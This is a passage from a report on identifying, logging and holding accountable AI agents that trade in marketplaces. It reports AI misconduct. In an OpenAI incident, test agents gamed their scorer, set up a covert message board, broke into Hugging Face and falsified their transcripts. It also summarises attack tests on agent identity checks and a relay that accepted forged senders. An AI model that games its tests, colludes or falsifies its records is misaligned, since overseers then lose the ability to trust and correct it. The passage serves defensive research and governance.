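3. The wholesaler's checkpoint, which is ordinary code outside the language model, verifies the signature and the certificate. The certificate must come from an authority the wholesaler recognises, that authority may vouch only for its own organisation, and the dates must be valid. Neither the agent nor the shop may be on the wholesaler's list of revoked identities.
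4. The checkpoint confirms that the wholesaler's own agent is running the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions).
5. The wholesaler's agent looks up the stock. The checkpoint inspects every database call and refuses any change to the wholesaler's records, because the request came from outside.
6. Each allowed action goes into a signed log, with the requesting agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a fingerprint of the details.

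An organisation revokes an agent's certificate by adding the agent to its list and refusing further requests from it. It can also revoke a whole partner. But if the shop discovers that someone has stolen its agent's key, every company it deals with needs to know, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a system for notifying them.

The fifth step also needs changing for trade. The simulated organisations resembled universities, with admissions, registrar and financial aid offices, so it makes sense that an outsider cannot alter a student's record. A wholesaler has to let outsiders change some records so that shops can place orders.

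For the tests, Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack, mostly with 75 trials each: five wordings, on five models, three times over. Five judge models voted on whether the attack had failed. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Failed with no checks | Failed with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Impersonator presents a certificate that nobody can verify | 53% | 100% |
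| Certificate has expired | 54% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the model behind a valid identity | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share that failed rose from 43% to 84%. The researchers inferred some results for three of them from the design; on the other 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request. Results for attacks that no check addressed differed by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

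The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might refuse more of the attacks on their own. That matters less for the attacks that always failed, because code rejected them before any model could decide. A bigger weakness is that the simulation ran in a single process on one computer, so no credentials crossed a real network between companies that distrust each other.

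The last row of the table covers what the paper calls collusion. The agents all had valid credentials, and their requests looked exactly like a legitimate task involving two offices. ATI flagged these requests for review and let them through. The same would happen with two certified pricing agents that fix prices. The market operator could use their identities to find out whom to ask about a suspicious deal, but only after something else had raised the suspicion.

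In the tests, each organisation checked only the setup of its own agents. The software that Nguyen and Husain released also lets the caller send a signed report of the model, tools and prompt it is running. The receiver compares this report with the version the caller's organisation approved. But the caller's own computer produces the report, so a dishonest shop could approve one pricing agent and run another.

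### When one agent hires another

The certificate in the example shows that the purchasing agent belongs to the shop, but not what the shop allowed it to do. Handing over the password is the simplest way to give an agent access to an account, but then the agent can do everything its owner can, and the owner can stop it only by changing the password. A delegated credential is a signed token that gives the agent limited authority for a limited time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI agents that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user permits the agent to do. The user can revoke the permission without changing the account.

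It becomes less clear who is responsible when agents pass work on to other agents. Suppose a shopper authorises an assistant to spend up to $20 on a charger by Friday. The assistant hires a bargain-finding agent from another company, which hires a negotiating agent from a third. The negotiator buys a charger for $19.20 because the seller pays it a commission, although another shop sells the same one for $14.70. The purchase is within the shopper's limit, and every token is valid. The assistant's company can say it asked for a bargain, the bargain-finder's company can say it hired a specialist, and the negotiator's company has never heard of the shopper.

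An investigator could at least reconstruct this chain with good credentials. Each token would have to identify the original principal and the agent that passed the task on, and no agent could pass on more authority than it had received. Few systems record this information today. Nguyen and Husain left delegation tokens out of their simulation because a single checkpoint had full visibility, and their log does not record who delegated to whom.

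Even a perfect chain doesn't settle who should pay. The shopper is in the worst position to find out what went wrong, so a market operator could set a rule in advance. For example, the company that dealt with the shopper would compensate her and could then recover the money from the company it had hired. This would give the first company a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully. A mandate is needed for a separate problem, which is deciding what an agent may agree to on a principal's behalf.

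### Where the standards stand

There is no settled standard for agent identity yet. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on a possible basis for one with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys, and how they can connect what an agent does to a human's authorisation.

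The paper proposes a demonstration project that would adapt existing standards. OAuth and OpenID Connect would handle permissions and logins, SPIFFE would give running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM would create and remove identities across many systems at once. SCIM could also help with the revocation problem in ATI.

However, the project would start with agents inside a company. Booth and colleagues say it won't cover external agents from untrusted sources at first, though later versions might. A firm that owns both charger shops would therefore get help sooner than a marketplace where rival shops, shoppers and unknown agents meet. This order makes sense for NIST, which wants to produce a guide that works with commercial products, but it leaves the harder part of the problem to others.

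*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November, says NIST received over 600 formal responses. It still calls the demonstration project "planned". The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been drafting token formats for identifying running software, and ATI's released package already uses two of these drafts. Companies that adopt agents now will therefore have to choose an identity system before they know which one their trading partners will recognise.

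### A precedent from finance

Financial regulation already covers a narrower version of this problem. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, an investment firm must report its trades to a regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the firm by an international code, along with the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one that determined how to execute it. The firm must give each algorithm a code unique to a particular set of program code or trading strategy, use that code consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

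If two trading algorithms behave suspiciously, the regulator can pull up all the trades that carry their codes and ask the firms to describe the strategies. The regulator can't explain the trades from the codes alone, and a firm could label its algorithms badly. But a firm gains little by giving an algorithm with a poor record a new code, because the new code appears under the same firm's name and the firm is responsible for all its algorithms.

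This works partly because entry is difficult. Only authorised firms have to file these reports, and regulators know who they are and can take away their licences. An agent marketplace could copy this arrangement by admitting only registered businesses as sellers and making each one label its agents. Shoppers' agents are harder to register, since there may be millions of them, but they are less likely to form a cartel.

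### Amazon and the agents that do not announce themselves

A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can change. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for a user. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal when the assistant was active. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges that within 24 hours of it blocking the assistant, Perplexity released an update to get around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

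Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a California equivalent. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned it on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back, but never connect directly to Amazon's servers.

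The ruling has limited implications for accountability, because Smith confined it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. It says that Muse does not identify itself either, and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

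Amazon already knows which customer is responsible for a purchase, because the customer has an account. In Chan and colleagues' terms, it has identity binding but no agent ID, so it cannot tell whether the customer or the assistant is clicking. Delegated credentials would give Amazon that information, and the customer would not have to share a password with anyone.

They would not end the dispute, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon launched AI agents in 2025 and may have commercial reasons to keep others out. It replies that a business should be free to decide whether to work with shopping agents, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's decision. A rule that agents must identify themselves will work better if it also limits the grounds on which a large marketplace can block them. Otherwise, agents that comply will be worse off than those that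 disguise themselves as Chrome browsers.

### How the link to the owner can fail

Even where everyone accepts the need for IDs, an owner can shed an agent's bad record by changing the agent slightly. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters shifted. There is no agreed threshold at which an altered agent becomes a new one, and technical identifiers do not supply one. In ATI, an agent's identifier comes from its key, so a new key gives it a new identifier, and adding a comma to the system prompt completely changes the prompt's fingerprint. These methods can prove that two things are identical but cannot measure how similar they are. It is safer to attach the record to the principal, as the financial rules effectively do, so that if the charger shop has three violations, its next agent starts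 with three.

This gives owners a reason to pose as several principals, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. In an agent marketplace, a buying group that controls 30% of demand could register as three groups of 10% each and stay under a 15% limit. One owner could also run both charger shops under different company names and charge $19.20 in each, while shoppers believed they were comparing rivals. Checking that each company exists would not reveal the shared owner. The market operator would have to ask who owns the companies, and people who want to hide ownership are experienced at doing so.

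Stolen keys defeat identity checks more directly. A thief with the purchasing agent's private key and certificate can send requests that pass every check on the sender, and ATI cannot detect the theft. The "impersonator" in the tests had only a certificate that nobody could verify, so the 100% success rate does not apply to real theft. Short validity periods limit the damage. A thief who cannot renew a one-day certificate can use it for at most a day, whereas with a yearly certificate the damage depends on how quickly the owner notices the theft. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long recovery takes. In their testbed, the expiry date was also outside the signed part of the certificate, so an attacker might be able to extend it, although this would be easy to fix.

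Finally, an agent may accept an impostor as its owner. Language models have to judge identity from what people write to them unless other software does it for them. Without checks, most outsiders who asked for a student's grades got past the models in the ATI tests. A model should therefore never decide who its principal is. But moving the decision into code only helps if the certificate authority gave the certificate to the right party. If an employee persuades it to issue one for an agent the company never approved, that agent will pass every later check. ATI deals only with what happens after a certificate has been issued, so people still have to do the initial vetting.

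### The case for anonymity

Better identification makes these tricks harder but reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people whose details become public, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Attackers could also use IDs to pick out valuable targets. The names can also be sensitive for businesses. If competitors can see that a shop's agents have contacted a new wholesaler, they may guess what the shop plans to sell.

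Anonymity makes agents harder to regulate, but it can also make a cartel harder to keep together. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that help collusion last, including a small group that meets repeatedly, members who can see what the others do, and a credible way to punish cheats. Lasting names help with all of these because members can recognise each other from one deal to the next, which is harder when agents can easily return under new names.

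How much this helps depends on the market. In the charger market, a shop that breaks the high price gains about $70 in one round, but each round of ordinary competition afterwards costs it about $117. Hiding the names makes no difference when there are only two shops, because the shop that did not cut its price knows who did. With 30 sellers, a price war would still punish the cheat, but it would also hurt the other 29. The cartel would prefer to punish only the cheat, for example by excluding it from a shared delivery scheme, but it needs the cheat's name to do that. This argument comes from the theory of repeated games, and how far anonymity destabilises cartels of language model agents remains to be tested.

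### Pseudonyms that an auditor can lift

The aims conflict less than they seem to, because most of the people who need a name are not the ones who could misuse it. A regulator, unlike a rival, has to know who is behind a pricing agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and reveal them when necessary, as internet providers can do for a criminal investigation. Similarly, under the financial rules, the regulator already receives the names and algorithm codes, while other traders on an exchange can often see only that someone has placed an order.

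On an agent marketplace, this could work as follows. Each business proves its identity to a registrar, which gives it a pseudonym for its agents to use. The registrar signs a certificate confirming that a real, registered business stands behind the pseudonym. To produce the pseudonym, it could compute

pseudonym = fingerprint(secret, company number, marketplace, month)

All the company's agents would then have the same pseudonym for a month, whichever model they ran on, so a copy or slightly altered version of an agent wouldn't count as a newcomer. Company numbers are public, so without the secret anyone could compute every company's fingerprint and match it to a pseudonym. The pseudonym changes the next month, and counterparties have to start afresh. The registrar can still connect the old and new pseudonyms, so penalties carry over.

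How long a pseudonym should last is a compromise. If it lasts for years, it is almost as useful to a cartel as a name, but if it changes with every deal, a shopper's agent cannot avoid a shop that cheated it yesterday. The registrar can reduce the second problem by attaching a rating to each new pseudonym, as long as the rating is too coarse to identify the shop.

Somebody also has to decide when an auditor may learn the name behind a pseudonym, and Chan and colleagues leave this question open. A designer could require the auditor to give written grounds, such as a complaint or a suspicious pattern of prices, and to get approval from someone independent of both the auditor and the market operator. The auditor would ask about particular pseudonyms rather than receive the whole list. The registrar would record each request and tell the business afterwards, unless telling it would spoil an investigation.

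Splitting an encryption key between two organisations can also stop the registrar from revealing names on its own. The registrar encrypts the list with a key K, chooses a random number A of the same length, and computes B = K − A, wrapping round at zero like a clock. The registrar keeps A, an independent body keeps B, and both delete K. Neither number alone gives any information about the key, but adding them restores it. The split protects only the stored list, because the registrar still sees each name when a business signs up. However, a thief who later breaks into just one of the two organisations gets nothing useful.

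Pseudonyms cannot stop businesses from identifying each other if they want to. The charger shop's agent can tell its rival which shop it works for, and prove it by changing a price on the shop's website at an agreed minute. The market operator can catch agents doing this by message only if it has a record of what they wrote.

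## Recording what agents say to one another

Suppose both charger shops raise their price from $14.70 to $19.20 at 10:15 one morning. A log of the agents' actions would show the two price changes and their times, but not whether the agents had agreed on the price by message, one had followed the other, or their wholesaler had raised its own price. The messages can show an agreement if one agent wrote "Let's both charge $19.20" and the other accepted. Messages alone are not enough to show a concerted practice, which also requires later conduct on the market.

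### What a useful record holds

For each message, the record needs the full text, the sender, the recipients and the time. For each action, it needs what the agent did, the result and the authority the agent relied on, such as its owner's permission to charge up to $25. The record should also cover shared memory, meaning files or databases that several agents can use. One agent can leave a note there and another can read it later without either sending a message, so the record has to include reading as well as writing.

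Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging system that stores eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked it against, whether a person approved it, what actually ran, what changed, what material the agent had read, which versions of the code were running, and which agent had asked for the work. Keeping these in separate fields makes the record much easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search of the proper field returned only the right one.

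A missing field in a log can do more damage than missing entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule can be impossible to check however much the log contains. If a marketplace requires a person to approve every order above $500 but its log has no field for approvals, even a record of every order will not show whether anyone broke the rule.

Records from different firms also have to be matched with one another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, notes that some communication records need extra information to link each message to its participants across system boundaries. One shop's log may list a message as number 41 and the other's as number 7, so both need a common conversation number. The firms' clocks also have to agree, or the logs may show events in the wrong order. If shop A raises its price at 10:15 and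 shop B follows at 10:16, but A's clock is two minutes fast, A will look like the follower.

People disagree about whether to record a model's reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, may contain private information, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging. Leaving it out is a serious loss for detecting collusion, because two pricing agents can collude without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether the agents' reasoning concludes that undercutting is pointless because the rival will match it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model acted, but it may be the only text available. It seems better to record it and restrict access than to leave it out.

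### How an append-only log works

People can add entries to an append-only log, but they cannot change or remove old ones undetected. Each entry usually contains a hash of the previous entry. A hash is the kind of fingerprint that software computes when it signs a message.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 17, adding the number in the message (ignoring its punctuation) and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 000 as the previous fingerprint.

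| Entry | Message | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop A: "I charge $14.70." | 000 | 470 |
| 2 | Shop B: "Let's both charge $19.20." | 470 | 910 |
| 3 | Shop A: "Agreed, from 10:15." | 910 | 485 |

For entry 2, for example, 17 × 470 + 1920 = 9910, which gives 910.

Suppose shop B's owner changes the $19.20 in entry 2 to $14.70. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 460, because 17 × 470 + 1470 = 9460. But entry 3 still contains 910, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see that somebody has tampered with the log.

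The owner could write 460 into entry 3 as well. This changes entry 3's own fingerprint from 485 to 835, so the owner would also have to correct every later entry. A computer can do that quickly, even for a million entries, so the chain is only useful if somebody else holds a later fingerprint. If the shop sent 485 to a regulator at 10:16, the regulator can tell that a log ending in 835 has been altered.

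With the toy formula, the owner could still cheat by changing $19.20 to $29.20, which also gives 910. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of up to 78 digits and makes it impractical to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a real chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, since no later entry contained its fingerprint. Locking the fingerprints in batches of 100 closed this gap. Someone could also keep two complete logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a trading partner. Each log is consistent, so checking either alone reveals nothing. The researchers caught this by publishing a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, which they estimate would cost about $2.30 per 100,000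 entries on one of the cheaper networks. Parties that already trust the same outsider can use a simpler method, such as sending the fingerprints to them.

The whole system added little overhead, about 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes of storage per entry. A marketplace with a million entries a day would need less than 200 gigabytes a year, not counting the full text of the messages.

### Who writes the record

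A chain of cryptographic fingerprints can show that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. Its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, usually the agent's own operator.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks that run an agent, call tools for it and record what happened. They found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. They then added a hash chain, which links log entries so that later changes can be detected, to one framework and made it record false information. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

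Records can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one action at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason from 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each record looked orderly.

Careful readers miss many alterations to agents' records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place each, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes, and a panel of people noticed 37%. A separate recorder outside the agent's software worked much better. It kept its own list of everything that passed between the software and the model, and a program compared this list with the agent's record to find anything the agent's record had left out or made up. In the strictest test, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations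 and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies matched the outside list exactly, so an investigator who distrusts the organization running an agent might be able to get a second account from the company that supplies the model.

A marketplace could have each participant sign a log of its own part instead of relying on one writer. Reid and colleagues recommend this where several organisations share an environment. Signing commits each participant to its version of events. *AUDITA* (2026) describes PeerReview, an older system for computer networks in which every machine signs its messages into a tamper-evident log and others check the logs. If they detect a fault, they can trace it to the machine responsible, and an honest machine can always defend itself against a false accusation.

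This arrangement suits disputes, where the parties want different things. But two colluding shops both want to hide the evidence, and if they leave the same message out of both logs, the logs will still agree. Catching collusion requires at least one log kept by a party that has nothing to gain from the collusion.

### A shared log, and a forged one

The market operator is the obvious candidate to keep the record. It can require agents to send all their messages through a relay, which is software that passes them on and keeps a copy. But the relay has to establish for itself who sent each message, as Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found with their own system in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* The system was meant for medical research and had passed all its own tests. Each agent ran in a separate container and could reach the others only through a relay with a log.

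Researchers took over one agent and tried twelve attacks, 100 times each. The relay blocked all 500 attempts to get around it or to break its rules about who could write to whom. But the agent succeeded every time it tried to impersonate another agent, read another agent's messages, mark those messages as dealt with so that nobody would process them, or read the whole log. The reads left no trace. The relay accepted the sender's name written in each message without checking it, so the log listed all 100 forged messages under the victim's name, and anyone investigating afterwards would have confidently blamed the wrong agent.

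The repair took about 80 lines of code. Each agent got a secret credential, and the relay used that credential to identify the sender. The relay then blocked every attack and recorded each refused request under the name of the agent that really made it. The repair added roughly a quarter of a millisecond per message. The attacker was a script, so the experiment shows what a hijacked agent could do, but not how often a language model would try it.

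A shared log depends heavily on trusting the market operator, which may have little reason to look for collusion. With the demand curve from the charger market, a marketplace that takes 10% of sales earns about $139 a round when the shops compete and about $141 when they both charge $19.20. Someone outside the marketplace should therefore hold the fingerprints, and probably a copy of the log.

### Receipts from the other side

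A fourth possibility is for the party that receives a request to sign a statement of what it received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for such receipts, called Sello. Its main aim is to let an agent's owner find out what the agent did, even if the agent or the company running it is lying.

Suppose a shopper's agent orders a charger:

1. The agent presents a signed token that proves it has permission to act. The token also contains the shopper's public encryption key, so the agent cannot swap in a different key without spoiling the signature.
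2. The shop checks the token and either carries out the order or refuses it.
3. The shop writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the answer.
4. The shop encrypts the receipt so that only the shopper can read it, and signs it with the shop's own key.
5. The shop sends the receipt to a public append-only log, which returns proof that the receipt is in it.
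6. The shopper later looks up all receipts for that token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts them.

Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. On an ordinary laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude sending receipts over a network, which a shop could do after answering the customer.

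The receipt contains only fingerprints of the request and the answer. It can prove that a given text is the one the shop received, but only if somebody has kept the text.

Receipts can go missing in several ways. If the agent deals with someone who doesn't issue them, no receipt exists. A log could also return 10 receipts when it holds 20, and all 10 would pass every check. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it. A dishonest shop could write a false receipt, and the protocol assumes that at least one of the services an agent deals with is honest.

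That assumption fails in the case that matters most here. If shop A's agent proposes a price to shop B's agent, the receiver is the other member of the cartel. Even if it issued an honest receipt, only shop A's owner could read it, and the owner is making more money than before and so has little reason to report it. Figuera sketches an extension, which nobody has built, that would fix the second problem by encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, so that the regulator could open it without the owner's help.

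Another difficulty is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero, adding that services have no reason to issue receipts yet. That could change if a law required receipts, if payment systems paid only sellers that issue them, or if customers preferred such sellers. A market operator could achieve adoption faster by making receipts a condition of trading.

### Who may read the record

A complete log is dangerous to keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it may contain whole tasks, the agent's reasoning and personal data, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. On a marketplace, it would also contain trade secrets, such as what each shop pays its wholesaler and the lowest price its agent will accept. If competing shops could read the log, it would become an illegal exchange of sensitive information.

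Agents should therefore have no access to the log, and people should have access only for a stated purpose. One way to do this is to seal the text of each entry and open it only for cause, such as a complaint or a suspicious run of prices. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the open log contains only fingerprints and basic facts such as the time and the tool used. The full text is stored elsewhere, and each entry has its own encryption key. The software derives each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master key.

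An auditor investigating 3 of 1,000 entries receives the keys to those three and can't work out the others. After opening an entry, the auditor computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one in the log, so the shop cannot hand over a doctored version.

The agent's operator holds the master key and could refuse to cooperate. Anyone who obtains a batch key can also open every entry in that batch. For collusion cases, it would be safer to give the keys to an independent body or split them between two organisations, as with the list of names behind the pseudonyms. Opening a conversation could require the same written grounds and outside approval that an auditor needs to lift a pseudonym.

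European data protection law can require a firm to erase personal data, but an append-only log is built to prevent erasure. If the firm encrypts each entry's text with a separate key, it can make an entry unreadable by destroying that key. The entry's fingerprint stays in place, so the chain still passes its check. The firm must also destroy or replace the batch key, since the software could otherwise use it to derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that this satisfies the law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining facts reveal.

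A fingerprint can reveal the text behind it when there are few possible texts. For example, there are only 1,001 possible prices from $10.00 to $20.00, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. Adding a long random number to each text before computing its fingerprint, and keeping that number secret, prevents this. Sello's receipts also leak information. Their contents are sealed, but the public log shows which service signed each one, so a competitor could track how busy a shop is.

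Keeping the text for a long time puts people's privacy at risk, but deleting it early can destroy evidence of collusion, which often takes a while to notice. If it takes six months of prices to raise a suspicion, a log that keeps only six months of messages will already be losing its earliest entries, which are the most likely to contain the agreement. A marketplace could keep the fingerprints for years, because they are small and pose little risk, and delete the text sooner unless someone has opened an investigation. The fingerprints would still help authenticate any copy that a participant had kept.

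### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Neither duty applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

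Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. More importantly for trading agents, "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that sets the price of phone chargers would probably fall outside it. Even after 2027, the duty to log its messages would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the marketplace's terms.

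An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should build logs that include the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. Firms that use agents should protect these logs and set up alerts.

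When several agents work together, a non-binding principle says that whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) should keep their records consistent across firms. That makes sense for agents on a common project, but two rival shops have no such layer between them. The nearest equivalent is the market operator, which can ignore the principle.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

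Good records are of little use unless someone understands them and has to respond. OpenAI learned this when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a very difficult cybersecurity test, but the agents improvised a message board on an internal service they could all reach.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the intrusion. The agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and they divided up the work by assigning each other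 tasks.

There had been warnings for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give this sequence:

- In late May, one team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
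- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service. The people who responded the next day found a serious break-in and closed it, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered that agents were talking to each other.
- Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.
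- Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. Among other things, they downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that uncovered all this. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion three days earlier.

Agents should sometimes be allowed to talk to one another. OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, and it trains its models to work together through an official tool, which is easy to log. The improvised board, by contrast, was a side effect of a service built for something else, and outside investigators had to work out the times of the messages afterwards. A log covers only the channels someone has attached it to. On a marketplace, agents could leave notes in product descriptions, reviews or delivery instructions, so the operator should treat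 any place where one agent can write and another can read as a channel. Agents can also hide a message inside ordinary text, where it can be logged without anyone noticing it.

Agents must also be unable to alter the record. Many agents in the incident tried to alter it to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different copies of the record. Either way, the software that writes the log should run somewhere the agent cannot reach. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST has called for this kind of protection.

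### Reading the record and acting on it

One person reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would need almost five working weeks. The agents also used their own terms, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it was not supposed to have. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the messages, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the AI sometimes missed evidence or was confidently wrong.

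A marketplace can make its records easier to read by requiring agents to write in a human language and to put every offer into a fixed form with the price, quantity and delivery date. Reid and colleagues also recommend agreeing beforehand on what terms such as "delivery" mean. They warn that training agents until the logs look clean may teach them to collude in ways that the logs do not show.

The people harmed often can't read the record themselves. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for the agents' traces. The outside investigators got better access, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and six days at OpenAI's premises, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it. All of this access depended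 on OpenAI's willingness, and a shopper who suspects two pricing agents of collusion has far less leverage than Hugging Face. A marketplace's rules should therefore specify in advance who can request records on behalf of excluded parties and what must be redacted first, such as passwords.

People cannot rely on the agents to report problems. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

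An alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June people had seen the message board, understood roughly what it was, and let the test continue. OpenAI has since clarified when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, which it was not in June. A market operator could apply the same rule to suspicious messages between pricing agents, as long as it names the person who has to decide.

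## Requiring a principal's authority for agreements between agents

Suppose the marketplace's log shows that a charger shop's purchasing agent agreed to buy 1,000 chargers from a wholesaler at $12 each. The shop's owner had told the agent to buy at most 500 and pay at most $10 each. The wholesaler wants its $12,000 and has an accurate record of the deal, but the record doesn't show whether the agent had the authority to make it.

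### When an agreement binds the principal

Under the law of agency in most common-law countries, an agent's deal can bind its principal in three ways. The agent has actual authority if the principal gave it permission, expressly or by implication. The purchasing agent had actual authority to buy 500 chargers at $10. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's behaviour led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. If the shop had paid for several similar orders without complaint, the wholesaler could probably rely on apparent authority, since it knew nothing of the new limit. The agent's own assurances would not be enough. The principal can also approve the deal after learning about it, which lawyers call ratification. The owner might do this if the price of chargers had since risen to $15. Selling the chargers without protest could also count as approval.

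These rules fit AI agents awkwardly because software is not a legal person. A court may treat the agent as the shop's tool, like a fax machine. The shop could then be worse off than if it had sent a careless employee, because it could not argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The owner would instead have to argue that the order was a mistake and that the wholesaler should have noticed.

### Laws on automated contracts

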